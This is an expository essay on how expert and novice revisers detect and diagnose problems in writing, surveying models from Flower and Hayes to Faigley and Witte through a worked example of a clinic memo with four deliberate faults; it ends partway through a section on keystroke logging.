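# How expert and novice revisers detect and diagnose problems in writing

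## Levels of problems, and the difference between noticing and explaining them

Researchers in education and psychology have studied revision closely since about 1980, mostly by comparing experienced writers with students. They have repeatedly reported that experienced writers look for problems of argument, structure and audience, while beginners mostly fix words and sentences. Linda Flower put this bluntly in *Revising Writer-Based Prose* (1981), writing that experienced writers keep reworking their papers while novices correct the spelling.

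The same research separates noticing a problem from diagnosing it, though people often call both "spotting mistakes." A person may notice that a passage is wrong without being able to say how. Identifying the kind of fault is harder, but it usually points to a repair. This distinction and the one between levels of problems both matter when reviewing a draft written by a language model (an AI system that generates text), now a common task in offices and classrooms. Fluent AI prose is grammatical and smooth whether or not its content is sound, so a reviewer who looks only for clumsy or incorrect sentences may find nothing to mark.

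### What revision covers

The meaning of "revision" has widened over time. Parr (1989) writes that textbooks once treated revision as tidying a finished draft, so researchers counted the changes people made on the page. By this measure, thirteen-year-olds appeared to revise better than seventeen-year-olds in a 1977 American national assessment. Parr thinks the older pupils had probably made more of their changes mentally, before writing anything down. Guislain (1988), in *Revision*, urges caution about the comparison because the seventeen-year-olds had a different writing task.

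Sommers (1980), in *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, broke with the older view by defining revision as a sequence of changes, each prompted by a cue, that continues throughout the writing. Jill Fitzgerald's later definition, reproduced in Haar's *Definitions and Distinctions*, is broader still: "making any changes at any point in the writing process", including those a writer makes only in the mind. Some researchers deliberately study a narrower range of changes. Haugaard and Dam-Jensen, for instance, look at changes visible in the text, including those writers make while drafting.

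Haar uses "editing" for changes to spelling, grammar, word use and other local matters, whereas full-scale revising may bring new sections or a fresh attempt at the whole document. Proofreading is narrower than editing and checks for departures from standard spelling, punctuation and usage, normally in a text whose content the writer regards as settled. Peter Elbow and Pat Belanoff make similar distinctions in a textbook that Haar describes: a writer can change the bones of a piece (its content), its muscles (how that content is expressed) or its skin (the conventions).

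Problems in a text can be local or global, though the border between the two is not sharp. A local problem is visible within a word or sentence, such as a spelling mistake or an awkward phrase. A global problem is a fault of argument, structure, purpose or fit to the audience, which a reader can see only by comparing sentences or by comparing the text with its aim. Kobayashi and Rinnert (2001), in *Factors Relating to EFL Writers' Discourse Level Revision Skills*, used three levels of fault (between sentences, within a paragraph and across an essay). They put ambiguous reference at the lowest level, although a reader may need two sentences to see it. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades editing on a similar scale, from correcting spelling, through grammar and local style, to reordering paragraphs and arguments.

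### Detection and diagnosis

Detection means noticing that something in a text is wrong, even if the reviser feels only a vague unease about a paragraph. Diagnosis means recognising the problem as one of a known kind, which suggests how to fix it. Flower, John Hayes and colleagues built their 1986 model of revision around these two terms. In *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, Becker quotes their description of experienced writers, who can see a problem as "a meaningful, familiar pattern" when novices often cannot.

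Researchers have used several methods to study noticing a problem separately from explaining it. In a 1983 study that Becker describes, Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia had sixth- and twelfth-grade pupils mark problems in essays, using green if they knew exactly what was wrong and red if they were unsure. Parr gave secondary school pupils one acceptable text and five spoiled ones, each with a different type of fault, and asked them in separate tasks to judge the text, pick its fault from a list, and repair it. Choosing from a list is presumably easier than naming a fault unprompted, so scores on that task may overstate the pupils' ability to diagnose problems. Kobayashi and Rinnert gave students a point for detection for underlining a faulty passage, and scored correction separately.

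Correction needs its own score because revisers can fix a problem without diagnosing it. A reviser who dislikes a paragraph can discard it and write a new one, which may remove the fault even if the reviser never understood it.

### A memo with four faults

Suppose a clinic manager writes to the clinic's patient panel, a group of patient volunteers, to ask for help with the wording of a reminder. Dr Shah and Mrs Cole are both women.

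> To: Patient panel
> From: Clinic manager
>
> We began sending patients text-message reminders in April. In March, patients missed 40 of 400 appointments. In May, when the clinic closed for a week, they missed 30 of 300. Missed appointments fell by a quarter, so the reminders are making patients more reliable. We will recieve funding to continue them until December. Dr Shah told Mrs Cole that she must approve the new wording before it goes out. You must read the attached draft and return your comments by Friday. We will disregard late comments. Panel members have been slow to answer in the past, and we will not tolerate this again. Anyone who cannot meet a simple deadline should consider whether they belong on the panel.

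The memo contains a misspelling, an unclear pronoun, a conclusion that its own figures do not support, and a tone that is wrong for its readers.

| Fault | Level | Detection alone | What diagnosis adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling ("recieve") | Local | "That word looks odd." | The i and the e are in the wrong order. Write "receive". |
| Unclear pronoun ("she") | Local | "I had to read that sentence twice." | "She" could be Dr Shah or Mrs Cole. Find out who approves the wording, and name her. |
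| Unsupported conclusion | Global | "I'm not quite convinced about the reminders." | The manager compared counts when the totals differed. 40 of 400 and 30 of 300 are both 10 per cent, so patients were no more reliable in May. Give the rate and withdraw the claim. |
| Wrong tone | Global | "The ending bothers me." | This is a reprimand to staff, and the readers are volunteers doing the clinic a favour. Turn the orders into requests and drop the threat. |

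The two columns hardly differ for the misspelling, since most people who notice the word can also correct it. They differ much more for the conclusion. A reviser who feels unconvinced but doesn't work out why might add "clearly" to strengthen the sentence, or cut the figures because they are hard to read. Either change would make the memo worse, and cutting the figures would also remove the evidence that could let someone else catch the error. Similarly, a reviser who senses a problem with the tone might put "please" before the order but leave the threat in place.

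Finding these faults also takes different kinds of reading. Guislain adapts a table from a 1987 chapter by Hayes, Flower and colleagues that matches reading skills to the problems they reveal. Readers need only decode words to find a spelling fault, but they must understand meaning to find an unclear reference, make inferences to find faulty logic, and consider the audience's needs to find an unsuitable tone. Someone who reads the memo only to check its words has no reason to divide 30 by 300. The tone fault fits Flower's distinction between writer-based prose, in which writers are in effect talking to themselves, and prose that takes the reader into account. The end of the memo expresses the manager's irritation and gives the volunteers no reason to help.

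### Faigley and Witte's classification of changes

Researchers who compare drafts need a way of sorting what a reviser has changed. The best-known scheme comes from Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte's 1981 article *Analyzing Revision*, and Guislain sets it out in full. It begins with a division between surface changes, which leave the information in a text as it was, and text-base changes, which add content or take it away. Each half then divides again, to give four kinds of change:

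- Formal changes concern spelling, tense, punctuation, abbreviation and layout. Correcting "recieve" is one.
- Meaning-preserving changes paraphrase the text. "Slow to reply" in place of "slow to answer" is an example.
- Microstructure changes alter the meaning, but so slightly that a summary of the text would stay the same. The manager might add the dates of the week when the clinic closed.
- Macrostructure changes alter the meaning enough to change a summary. Replacing the claim that the reminders work with a statement that the rate of missed appointments has not moved is a change of this kind.

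Faigley and Witte list the same six operations for every type of change except formal ones: additions, deletions, substitutions, permutations (the same material in a new order), distributions (the content of one passage spread over several) and consolidations (several passages merged into one).

The summary test makes the scheme useful because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Sommers sorted changes by operation and by the size of the unit, from word and phrase up to sentence and theme. Inserting "not" before "making patients more reliable" is a single-word change on her scale, but Faigley and Witte would class it as a macrostructure change because it reverses the memo's main claim.

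One limit of the scheme is that it classifies changes, and a change can be at a different level from the problem behind it. Replacing "You must read the attached draft" with "Would you please read the attached draft" keeps the meaning, so it counts as a surface change, but it repairs part of a global fault. The number of surface changes is therefore only a rough measure of the number of local problems. Researchers also cannot tell from a change on the page whether the reviser diagnosed anything. A later scheme, *A Product- and Process-Oriented Tagset for Revisions in Writing*, partly addresses this by including the trigger of each revision among the properties to record.

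Williams, writing about second-language writers, describes Faigley and Witte's method of measuring revision as the most widely used, but adds that few researchers in that field have adopted its full set of categories, partly because it is hard to get independent raters to agree. The basic division between changes that preserve meaning and changes that alter it has lasted better. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of schemes for labelling edits, notes that those with three levels typically still include this division.

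### The same memo, made fluent

Here is the memo after a competent polish that a hurried editor or a language model might give it. The spelling is correct and the pronoun is gone.

> To: Patient panel
> From: Clinic manager
>
> We began sending patients text-message reminders in April. In March, patients missed 40 of 400 appointments; in May, when the clinic closed for a week, they missed 30 of 300. This reduction of a quarter shows that the reminders are making patients more reliable, and we will receive funding to continue them until December. Mrs Cole must approve the new wording before it goes out. You must therefore read the attached draft and return your comments by Friday, as we will disregard any that arrive late. Panel members have been slow to reply in the past, and we will not tolerate further delays. Anyone unable to meet this simple deadline should consider whether they belong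 on the panel.

A summary of this version would match a summary of the original. The false conclusion remains, and the phrase "this reduction of a quarter shows" now ties it more closely to the figures. The scolding also remains, in better sentences. The revision removed the two places where a reader was likely to stumble. Stumbling is useful to a reviewer because it makes them reread the passage.

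Whoever polished the memo had to decide who the pronoun "she" referred to, and chose Mrs Cole. If the manager meant Dr Shah, the revision replaced an ambiguity that any careful reader could detect with a fluent but false statement that only someone at the clinic could recognize as wrong.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers who study revision rarely test people for expertise and instead classify them as experts by occupation or experience. Sommers compared twenty first-year students at Boston University and the University of Oklahoma with twenty adults who included journalists, editors and academics, and she said the groups differed mainly in how much writing experience they had. Faigley and Witte studied six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The 1986 study by Flower, Hayes and colleagues used students, teachers and professional writers. The novices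 range from first-year undergraduates to the fourth-graders in some of Scardamalia and Bereiter's work. Some researchers avoid the expert and novice pairing altogether. Becker notes that Huub van den Bergh and Gert Rijlaarsdam distinguish weak novices from good ones.

Groups chosen in this way differ in age and in what their teachers have asked of them, as well as in skill. Guislain cites a 1979 survey of 248 first-year students, about 70 per cent of whom reported that they had seldom or never had to revise beyond correcting errors. A student who corrects only errors may be unable to do more, or may have learned at school that this is what revision means. People revising in a foreign language also differ in how well they know it, which is why Kobayashi and Rinnert measured their Japanese students' English with a test and their writing experience with a questionnaire.

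Subject knowledge is the difference most easily mistaken for writing skill. Faigley and Witte listed familiarity with the subject among the things, besides skill, that affect how much and how a person revises. Becker reports Denis Alamargot and Lucile Chanquoy's view that knowing the topic can help, because writers then use less working memory to find and order ideas and have more left for everything else. A statistician who writes badly may catch the error in the clinic's figures at once, while a gifted editor softens the ending and misses the error. But knowledge can also get in the way. A receptionist who knows that Mrs Cole approves all the clinic's wording will know who "she" is and may never notice that the sentence is unclear. This tendency of people who already know the content to overlook what is unclear to others is called the knowledge effect.

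If a study gives editors a familiar subject and students an unfamiliar one, a difference in what they find cannot be attributed to skill in revising. One remedy is to give everyone the same information, as Marshall Atlas did in a 1979 letter-writing experiment that Flower describes. He gave basic writers from a community college and expert writers the same briefing on a proposed bus service for disabled people, and asked them to answer the same worried letter from a citizens' group. Seventy per cent of the experts included the key points from the briefing that addressed the group's worries, compared with 15 per cent of the basic writers. Atlas then repeated the experiment with a questionnaire to find out whether the basic writers had understood what the group wanted. Half had not, and the other half had understood it but still left it out of their letters.

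## How models of revision get from reading to repair

A reviser who stumbles over the unclear "she" in the clinic memo must still take several steps to improve the sentence. Psychologists who model revision try to identify those steps and the knowledge each requires. Cognitive models of writing in the 1970s had processes for planning a message and putting it into words, but none for revision, according to *A revisão de texto* (2010), a Brazilian review of the field. John Hayes and Linda Flower added a revision process in 1980.

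### Flower and Hayes's model of writing

Instead of treating rewriting as the last stage of writing, Flower and Hayes asked writers to voice their thoughts as they worked. They used the transcripts, called think-aloud protocols, to build a model of the mental processes involved. Their 1981 version, which Guislain reproduces, has three parts:

- The task environment is everything outside the writer that bears on the job, including the topic, the audience, the reason for writing and the text produced so far.
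- The writer's long-term memory holds knowledge of the topic, the audience and ways of planning a text.
- The writing processes are planning, translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing. Reviewing consists of evaluating and revising.

The processes have no fixed order, and a monitor controls when the writer moves between them. A writer can therefore review an idea before writing it down. If the clinic manager thinks of opening with a complaint, decides it would annoy the panel and thinks of another opening, the manager has already revised, though no draft will show it.

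The model gave little detail about how evaluating leads to revising, and it had no separate step for identifying the kind of problem the writer had found. Its diagram was also unclear in places. Hayes (1996) reworked the model in a chapter translated into Spanish as *Un nuevo marco para la comprensión de lo cognitivo y lo emocional*. He points out there that the 1980 diagram put the monitor in a box of the same rank as the three writing processes and joined it to them by lines with no direction.

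### Compare, diagnose, operate

Several researchers, including Sommers, explained revision as a response to dissonance, a mismatch between what a writer meant and what is on the page. Lillian Bridwell's 1980 model adds a decision, in which a writer who rereads a passage and senses dissonance chooses whether to change the text.

Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter turned the idea into a three-step cycle in 1983. Writers compare the text with their intentions and decide whether there is a problem. If there is, they diagnose it and then operate on the text by choosing a tactic and making the change. Suppose the clinic manager meant to sound friendly. On rereading "You must read the attached draft", the manager senses a mismatch, realises that the sentence is an order when it should be a request, and turns it into a question. If the manager instead decides that the panel needs a telling-off,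 the intention changes, the text stays the same and the cycle ends.

Becker notes that most writers read the version in their heads rather than the words in front of them. A writer who does this compares the intention with itself, rather than with the text, and so finds no mismatch. This is one way to explain the knowledge effect.

Scardamalia and Bereiter studied where the cycle breaks down in children by giving ninety pupils in grades 4, 6 and 8 (roughly ages nine to fourteen) a simplified routine that would take up less of their attention. After writing each sentence, a pupil chose one of eleven ready-made evaluations and explained the choice to the researcher. The pupil then chose one of six tactics and tried to carry it out before going on to the next sentence.

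Guislain reports that the pupils' evaluations were mostly appropriate. Their diagnoses, the reasons they gave for choosing an evaluation, were appropriate on average only among the eighth-graders. Older pupils were also better at choosing an effective tactic. Becker, describing what seems to be the same study, adds that the revisions usually did not improve the writing, although 74 per cent of the children thought the routine made writing easier.

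This is fairly direct evidence that children learn to detect problems before they learn to diagnose them, but the routine may exaggerate the gap. Pupils picked their evaluations from a list but had to give reasons in their own words, so some may have understood a problem that they couldn't explain. They also stopped after every sentence, which suits local problems better than faults of argument or structure, because those often show only when more of the text exists.

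It is also unclear whether the younger pupils lacked ability or practice. Scardamalia and Bereiter thought that people could learn to write easily and at length yet remain poor at diagnosing and fixing problems. Teachers can give pupils some of that practice by using the cycle as a classroom routine. *The Effects of Strategy Instruction with a CDO Procedure in General Education* (Sherman, 2011) evaluated a version that three teachers taught to 23 sixth-graders.

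Stephen Witte objected in 1985 that models of this kind start too late, with words already on the page. A writer may compose a "pre-text" mentally and fix its problems there, leaving little to change on paper. Any problems left unfixed will probably reappear in the draft.

### The 1986 model, step by step

Flower, Hayes, Linda Carey, Karen Schriver and James Stratman published a much more detailed model in 1986 and described it at greater length in 1987. They defined revision as an attempt to improve a plan or a text, which meets Witte's objection. The model has one column for the processes a reviser carries out and another for the knowledge the reviser uses and adds to. With Guislain's account, we can follow an editor through the clinic memo.

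The editor begins with a task definition, an idea of what revising this text requires. People seldom put it into words, but it determines their goals, the criteria they apply and the constraints they accept. An editor who thinks the job is proofreading will correct "recieve" and stop, while one who thinks the job is to get useful comments from volunteers will consider how the volunteers are likely to react. The definition can change partway through if the reviser learns something new, for example if the manager mentions that two panel members have just resigned.

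Next the editor reads to evaluate, building a mental picture of what the memo says and comparing that picture with the criteria. Someone who is grading the memo may read it differently from someone who wants to fix it.

If the comparison reveals a problem, the editor forms a problem representation, a mental picture of what is wrong. This picture may be vague ("I don't like the ending"), somewhat clearer ("the ending is too harsh") or precise ("this is a reprimand, and the readers are volunteers"). Diagnosis is therefore partly a matter of degree, though researchers usually score it as present or absent.

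The editor then chooses a strategy. The model has five:

- Ignore the problem. The editor leaves an awkward phrase alone because the memo has to go out in ten minutes.
- Delay. The editor makes a note about the tone and checks the figures first.
- Search for more information. The editor asks who approves the wording before replacing "she" with a name.
- Rewrite. The editor redrafts or paraphrases the passage without first working out what is wrong with it.
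- Revise by diagnosis. The editor uses a procedure that suits the kind of problem, such as turning orders into requests.

The model includes a "means-ends table", a mental store of procedures for fixing particular kinds of problem, which writers use when they revise by diagnosis. Hayes and colleagues called revising by diagnosis "revision", the same word they used for the whole activity. Hayes renamed it "repairing" in *What Triggers Revision?* (2004) to avoid the confusion.

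The last step is to change the text, the plan or both. Replacing "must" with "would you" changes only the text. Deciding that the memo should ask for help without mentioning past delays changes the plan, and several sentences will then have to change too. Hayes and colleagues thought that evaluating plans might matter more to revision quality than any other kind of evaluation.

### Reading skills and the problems they reveal

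Evaluation depends on reading. Here is the full 1987 table of reading skills, as Guislain adapts it. The examples are invented for a memo like the clinic's.

| Reading skill | Problem it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decode words | Spelling | "recieve" |
| Apply knowledge of grammar | Grammar | "The reminders is working." |
| Apply knowledge of meaning | Ambiguity, unclear reference | "She" could be either of two women. |
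| Make inferences | Faulty logic, inconsistency | A fall from 40 of 400 to 30 of 300 "shows" better attendance. |
| Use knowledge of the world | Errors of fact | The deadline is 31 April. |
| Apply the conventions of the genre | Faulty text structure | The memo has no heading and never states its business. |
| Work out the gist | Incoherence | Remarks on reminders, parking and funding add up to no message. |
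| Infer the writer's intentions and point of view | Disorganisation | Half of the request is at the start and half is at the end. |
| Consider the audience's needs | Unsuitable tone or complexity | Volunteers receive a reprimand. |

Except for considering the audience, a reader needs all these skills just to understand the memo, even when no one has asked for a critique. Many problems will therefore show up as difficulties in understanding, and someone who has not understood a text will struggle to revise it. Witte found in a 1983 study that students' revision decisions depended largely on how well they understood what they had read. Considering the audience is different because the reader has to imagine someone else's response. An editor can understand every sentence of the memo without wondering how a volunteer would react to it.

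Guislain uses the table to suggest why novices find mostly local problems. Novices may decode words and apply grammar so automatically that they notice faults in wording or grammar with little effort, while they still need deliberate attention to infer intentions and think about readers. Hayes and colleagues reported that novices were less likely than experts to work out the gist, infer what the writer was trying to do, or consider the reader's needs.

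They also reported that novices define the task narrowly, as work on sentences. Either a narrow task definition or weak reading skills would lead novices to correct spelling and leave the argument untouched. But the two problems call for different remedies. A novice who has defined the task too narrowly may need only a better instruction, whereas one who cannot follow the argument will not find its flaw however clear the instruction is.

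### Rewriting without a diagnosis

Diagnosis is optional in the 1986 model because a reviser can choose a strategy as soon as they detect a problem. An editor who dislikes the last four sentences of the clinic memo could write a good new ending from scratch without diagnosing the problem. Another editor could also produce a good ending by recognising the sentences as a reprimand, then turning the order into a request, removing the threat and keeping the deadline.

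Rewriting seems the easier choice, and Becker says that novices tend to prefer it for that reason. Its main drawback is that it strains working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it. A rewriter has to plan the new passage and put it into words while remembering what the old one was for, which can be too much if the passage is complex.

A reviser may also remove sound material along with the fault. An editor who never identified what was wrong with the ending has no particular reason to keep the deadline and may forget it. The rewrite can also repeat the original problem. Someone who dislikes the paragraph about missed appointments, but has not noticed that the two months had different totals, may write a clearer paragraph that makes the same false claim.

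Revising by diagnosis can also fail, because the diagnosis may be wrong. An editor who decides that the ending is wordy, when the problem is that it threatens the volunteers, will shorten it and leave the threat in place.

Experts sometimes rewrite too. Flower and colleagues proposed two rules, which Becker calls precedence and density, to explain how experts had dealt with a coach's letter in the study that accompanied the model. Under precedence, a reviser who discovers a global problem gives it priority and stops searching for other errors, since there is little point in correcting the memo's commas if its argument has to be replaced. Under density, a reviser who finds a great many problems judges that rewriting the whole text will be quicker than fixing them one at a time. In both cases, rewriting can remove faults that the reviser never noticed individually, so researchers cannot infer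 from a clean final draft that the reviser detected every problem.

Flower and colleagues thought that experts could avoid much of the slow work of reasoning out each problem afresh because their long-term memory holds many familiar kinds of problem. They compared experienced writers with chess masters, who in one study looked no further ahead than ordinary players but planned better moves. An experienced editor who sees a request in the last line of a long memo may immediately recognise it as a buried request and know to move it to the top, while a less experienced editor may feel only that the memo is slow to start.

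Because recognition of this kind is partly automatic, it leaves more working memory for problems that need thought. It presumably works best with problems the reviser has met often. The editor who spots the buried request may have no category for a comparison between unequal totals, which a statistician would recognise immediately. The chess comparison is only an analogy, so it does not show how many kinds of problem an expert editor knows or how editors learn them.

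Experts and novices also seem to differ in how they use the remaining strategies. According to Hayes and colleagues, experienced writers sometimes chose to ignore a problem, but inexperienced writers often did so by default and had fewer procedures to draw on. A novice who diagnoses a problem correctly may still be stuck if they don't know how to repair that kind of problem.

### Later models

Hayes's 1996 framework gave reading a larger role. *A revisão de texto* explains that he replaced revision with text interpretation as a basic process in the model. In Becker's account, the framework's three fundamental processes (text processing, reflection and text production) draw on resources in working and long-term memory. A writer who finds a problem through critical reading or reflection retrieves a suitable resource from long-term memory and applies it. Hayes thought experts succeeded partly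 because they read more skilfully, knew more about the topic and had a better sense of the audience.

If revision depends on critical reading, a poor revision may start with how the writer read the text. Teaching students a longer list of repairs will then do little for those who don't see what needs repairing. In 2004 Hayes called for more research on how to teach students to recognise and apply standards of text quality while they write.

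Ronald Kellogg, also writing in 1996, gave more attention to the limits of working memory. He adopted the psychologist Alan Baddeley's account, in which a central executive directs attention and works with one store for sounds and another for visual and spatial information. Kellogg divided writing into formulation (planning and turning plans into words), execution (writing or typing) and monitoring (reading and editing). These processes can run at the same time, and most need the central executive. A writer struggling to phrase a sentence therefore has less capacity left to check whether it follows from the one before.

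Butterfield, Hacker and Albertson brought much of this together in a 1996 review of research published since 1980, using a modernised version of the 1986 model. They separated cognition, which includes a reviser's knowledge, strategies and mental picture of the text, from metacognition, which is the reviser's understanding and control of those things. An editor may know how to check percentages, for example, and still not realise that the clinic memo calls for it. The reviewers also treated working memory as a limit on how well these influences can act together. An editor who has the knowledge and knows when to use it may still fail if there is too much else to keep in mind.

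Hayes explains in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* that he and his colleagues also left transcription, the work of getting words onto the page, out of their models until 2001 because they thought adults did it automatically. By then, research by Virginia Berninger and others had shown that transcription, including spelling, mattered a good deal in children's writing. This suggests another explanation for the results from the ninety pupils. The youngest may have had less attention for diagnosis because spelling and handwriting still took effort.

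### Objections and replies

Roussey, Piolat and Guercin (1990), in *Revising Strategies for Different Text Types*, objected that the 1987 model does not account for how often a reviser has to repeat the cycle. The model covers one correction at a time, but a text may need a dozen, and each can affect the others. If the clinic's editor removes the false conclusion, the sentence about continued funding may need a new justification. The reviser therefore also has to decide what order to make corrections in, and the model does not explain how people do this.

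Roussey and colleagues examined this order directly. They gave 48 ten-year-olds and 48 adults a short text about dolphins, either a story or a description, with three local errors (inside statements) and three global errors (in the arrangement of the statements). In the flawed story, for instance, the dolphins toss a net over a ball. Participants used a light pen to move words and statements on a screen, and the computer recorded every move. The researchers compared each person's moves with three ideal sequences: correcting both levels in a single pass, correcting the local errors and then the global ones, or beginning with the global errors.

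Roussey and colleagues analysed the correction sequences of the 52 people whose finished text was close to the correct version, and only 28 fitted one of the three strategies. Seven of the ten expert adults who revised the story corrected both levels together, compared with two of the twelve who revised the description. Only two adults, and no children, began with the global errors. Across all 96 participants, about three-quarters of the moves from one correction to the next went forward through the text. People apparently worked in order, but often abandoned any plan to deal with one level at a time. Roussey and colleagues suggest that a reviser working on one level may notice a more pressing problem at the other and turn to that.

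This fits poorly with the precedence rule, under which experts put global problems first, but the tasks were very different. The dolphin texts had only eight statements, some of them nonsensical, and it is hard to put statements in order before they make sense. Participants could also only move the material provided, not rewrite passages. The global errors concerned sequence and missing or irrelevant statements, and none required participants to judge whether an argument was sound or whether the text suited its audience.

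The 1987 model allows for repeated passes through a text, though it doesn't predict the order of corrections. Roussey and colleagues acknowledge that Hayes and his co-authors discussed the economical management of revision, in which the task definition determines how many passes a reviser will make. Huub van den Bergh and Gert Rijlaarsdam went further in the 1990s and built time into a model of writing, so that researchers could ask when each activity occurs. Becker notes that they saw the absence of time from Hayes's and Kellogg's 1996 models as a serious omission.

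Another objection is that comparing a text with an intended text makes sense for writers, who have access to their own intentions, but not for people reviewing someone else's work. This applies most clearly to Scardamalia and Bereiter's cycle, which starts from this comparison.

Hayes and colleagues avoided the difficulty by allowing several kinds of comparison. Guislain explains that a reviser may judge a text against general criteria for good texts or against what the other writer seems to have intended. An editor can see that "she" is ambiguous without knowing what the manager meant, and can spot the faulty conclusion from the figures alone. But the editor has to guess whether the manager meant to scold the panel, and a wrong guess could lead to a revision that the manager rejects. Anyone reviewing a language model's draft can similarly judge it against general criteria and the purpose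 of the assignment.

Even writers may not have a complete intention to compare with the text. Sommers described revision as bringing a text into line with intentions that keep changing. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, propose that one of the processes that generate content is "knowledge-constituting", which implies that people partly form their ideas as they write. If so, a mismatch does not always mean that the text is wrong. The manager may plan to praise the reminders, then write out the figures and discover that the plan was the mistake. Writers can respond by changing the intention in Scardamalia and Bereiter's cycle, or the plan in the 1986 model.

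### Which parts researchers can test

Researchers already test detection and diagnosis separately. They can also insert each kind of problem listed in the skills table into a text and see who finds it, which would show whether weak readers miss the kinds the table predicts. To test the importance of task definition, they can give similar revisers different instructions for the same text. If novices find more global problems when told to look for them, they had missed those problems at least partly because of how they first understood the task. Roussey and colleagues' records of moves show that researchers can also study the order of corrections.

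The claim that revision strains working memory is also testable. Becker notes that researchers have studied people writing while they hear irrelevant speech, repeat words aloud or do something else that occupies the central executive. If rewriting demands more memory than revising by diagnosis, such interference should harm rewriting more.

Other parts are harder to observe. Revisers usually leave their task definition unspoken, and asking them to state it may change it. Think-aloud protocols capture only part of what people think, and are probably least complete when diagnosis is fastest. An expert who recognises a buried request and moves it to the top in two seconds may not say why, so in a transcript this could look the same as a rewrite without a diagnosis.

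The model's flexibility also makes it hard to tell why an editor left a problem in place. If an editor keeps the clinic's false conclusion, at least three explanations fit: the editor did not detect it, detected it but chose to ignore it, or put off fixing it and then forgot. The final text is the same in each case, so researchers need a record made during the reading, such as marks on the page or spoken comments, to tell the explanations apart. Preferably, they also ask the editor afterwards about anything noticed but left alone.

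Butterfield, Hacker and Albertson concluded that researchers had obtained interpretable results on every part of their modernised model, but had not studied any part fully and had hardly begun to examine how the parts interact. It is therefore unclear, for instance, whether a broader task definition helps a reviser whose working memory is already full or only gives that person more to keep in mind.

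## What comparisons of successive drafts show

The simplest way to study revision is to compare a writer's successive drafts and count the changes. Writers can work normally, without having to voice their thoughts. Much of the early evidence that experienced writers revise differently from students came from such studies. But working out from the changes what the writer had noticed is harder than counting them.

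### Students and experienced writers over three drafts

Sommers had twenty students and twenty experienced adults each write an expressive, an explanatory and a persuasive essay and rewrite each one twice, which gave her nine drafts per person. She coded every change by operation (deletion, substitution, addition or reordering) and by level. The highest level was the theme, meaning the extended statement of one idea. She also interviewed the writers about their revisions and used the transcripts to rank each writer's main concerns.

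The students mainly changed words. They deleted and substituted, but rarely added or reordered. Most were uncomfortable with the word "revision", which they saw as their teachers' word, and spoke instead of scratching out or marking out. Sommers called their approach a "thesaurus philosophy of writing" because they believed rewording would solve most problems. They changed their ideas only when they tried out two or three opening paragraphs. They saw no reason to revise an essay that had come easily. They stopped revising once they thought the draft broke none of the rules they knew, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition.

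The experienced writers made changes at every level and used all four operations. They said their main aim was to find the shape of their argument, and that they worried less about wording until later drafts. Their next concern was the reader. One of them, writing about the energy crisis, replaced public examples with private ones, expecting these to be less controversial and therefore more persuasive.

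Sommers found that experienced writers made more changes at the sentence level than at any other. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so her contrast between experienced and novice writers depends a good deal on the interviews.

The students worried about repeating words and replaced the repeats with synonyms, but sometimes still made the same point twice, so the local change left a larger problem in place. A student revising the clinic memo might see "comments" in two consecutive sentences and change one to "responses", without asking whether volunteers need to know that the manager will disregard late comments.

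Sommers's article reports no counts of changes or ratings of the essays, so readers cannot check how large the differences were. Guislain thinks the experienced writers probably produced better essays. But their first drafts may have been better too, in which case the quality of the final drafts would be weak evidence of how much revision had helped.

### The amount of revision and the quality of the text

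Some early results suggested that better writers revise more, which would make the number of changes a rough measure of skill. In a 1974 study that Guislain describes, Charles Stallard found that fifteen good student writers made more revisions, and more substantial ones, than fifteen randomly selected students. But even the good writers worked mainly on surface features and words. Richard Beach (1976) compared extensive revisers with nonrevisers among 26 college students and found that the extensive revisers were better able to detach themselves from their texts. He did not have the drafts rated for quality, so he could not say whether extensive revision had produced better essays.

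In Lillian Bridwell's 1980 study, 100 twelfth-graders had one class period to write an essay describing a place and another to revise it. Independent evaluators rated the quality of both drafts and classified the changes. Guislain reports that the second drafts were longer and better than the first, and that 57 per cent of the revisions were at the surface or word level.

Essays that were revised more were not reliably better. One of the least revised papers received high ratings, while the most heavily revised papers received ratings from the top of the scale to the bottom. Differences in the quality of the first drafts could explain this. A student may make many changes because the draft is poor, or few because it already works, so the number of changes reflects the quality of the first draft as well as the student's skill at revising.

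Bridwell also found that students made more high-level revisions when they had more time, so her figure of 57 per cent may partly reflect the time allowed. The task probably mattered too, since a description of a place is less likely to contain errors in argument than a persuasive essay.

Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte (1981) compared revisions by six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. As expected, the inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. But the expert adults made fewer changes than the advanced students, which is another reason not to equate revising more with revising better.

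The experts revised differently when Faigley and Witte asked them to work on the inexperienced students' essays. According to Guislain, they differed from inexperienced writers particularly in making more macrostructure changes, which would alter a summary of the text. These revisions are better evidence of what experts can find than revisions of their own drafts, which may have contained few global problems.

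This result comes from only six people. They had not written the essays themselves, so the knowledge effect may account for part of the difference. People may also be more willing to discard a paragraph that someone else wrote.

Faigley and Witte warned that the number and type of changes depend on factors other than skill, such as the reason for writing, the genre, the length of the text and the writer's familiarity with the audience. They suggested that responding to these conditions might be part of writing skill. Researchers can at least hold the text constant, as Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues (1997) did in *La révision de texte*. They gave the same four narratives to 35 pupils in Secondary V, the last year of secondary school in Quebec, and to eight teachers of French. The narratives had problems at three levels based on Faigley and Witte's model. The teachers' revisions differed from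 the pupils' in more than the number of corrections.

### What keystroke logs add

Draft comparisons miss anything a writer types and then deletes before saving the next version, although Haugaard and Dam-Jensen count such changes as revision. Keystroke-logging software can capture these changes by recording what writers type and delete, how long they pause and where they move the cursor. If someone types 3,000 characters to produce a text of 2,000, the log shows that they deleted a third of what they typed.

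In *Discovery Through Writing*, Baaijen and Galbraith used keystroke logs to examine when revision is associated with better text. They analysed the work of 78 students at the University of Groningen, who each wrote an article for the university newspaper on whether growing dependence on computers and the internet was a good development. The students first listed ideas for ten minutes. For the next five minutes, some made an outline while the others summed up their opinion in one sentence. They all then had half an hour to write the article.

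The researchers combined the keystroke data into two measures:

- The first concerned structure. Students who wrote straight through from beginning to end were at one extreme. At the other were those who often went back to earlier passages, inserted text there or wrote sentences out of order.
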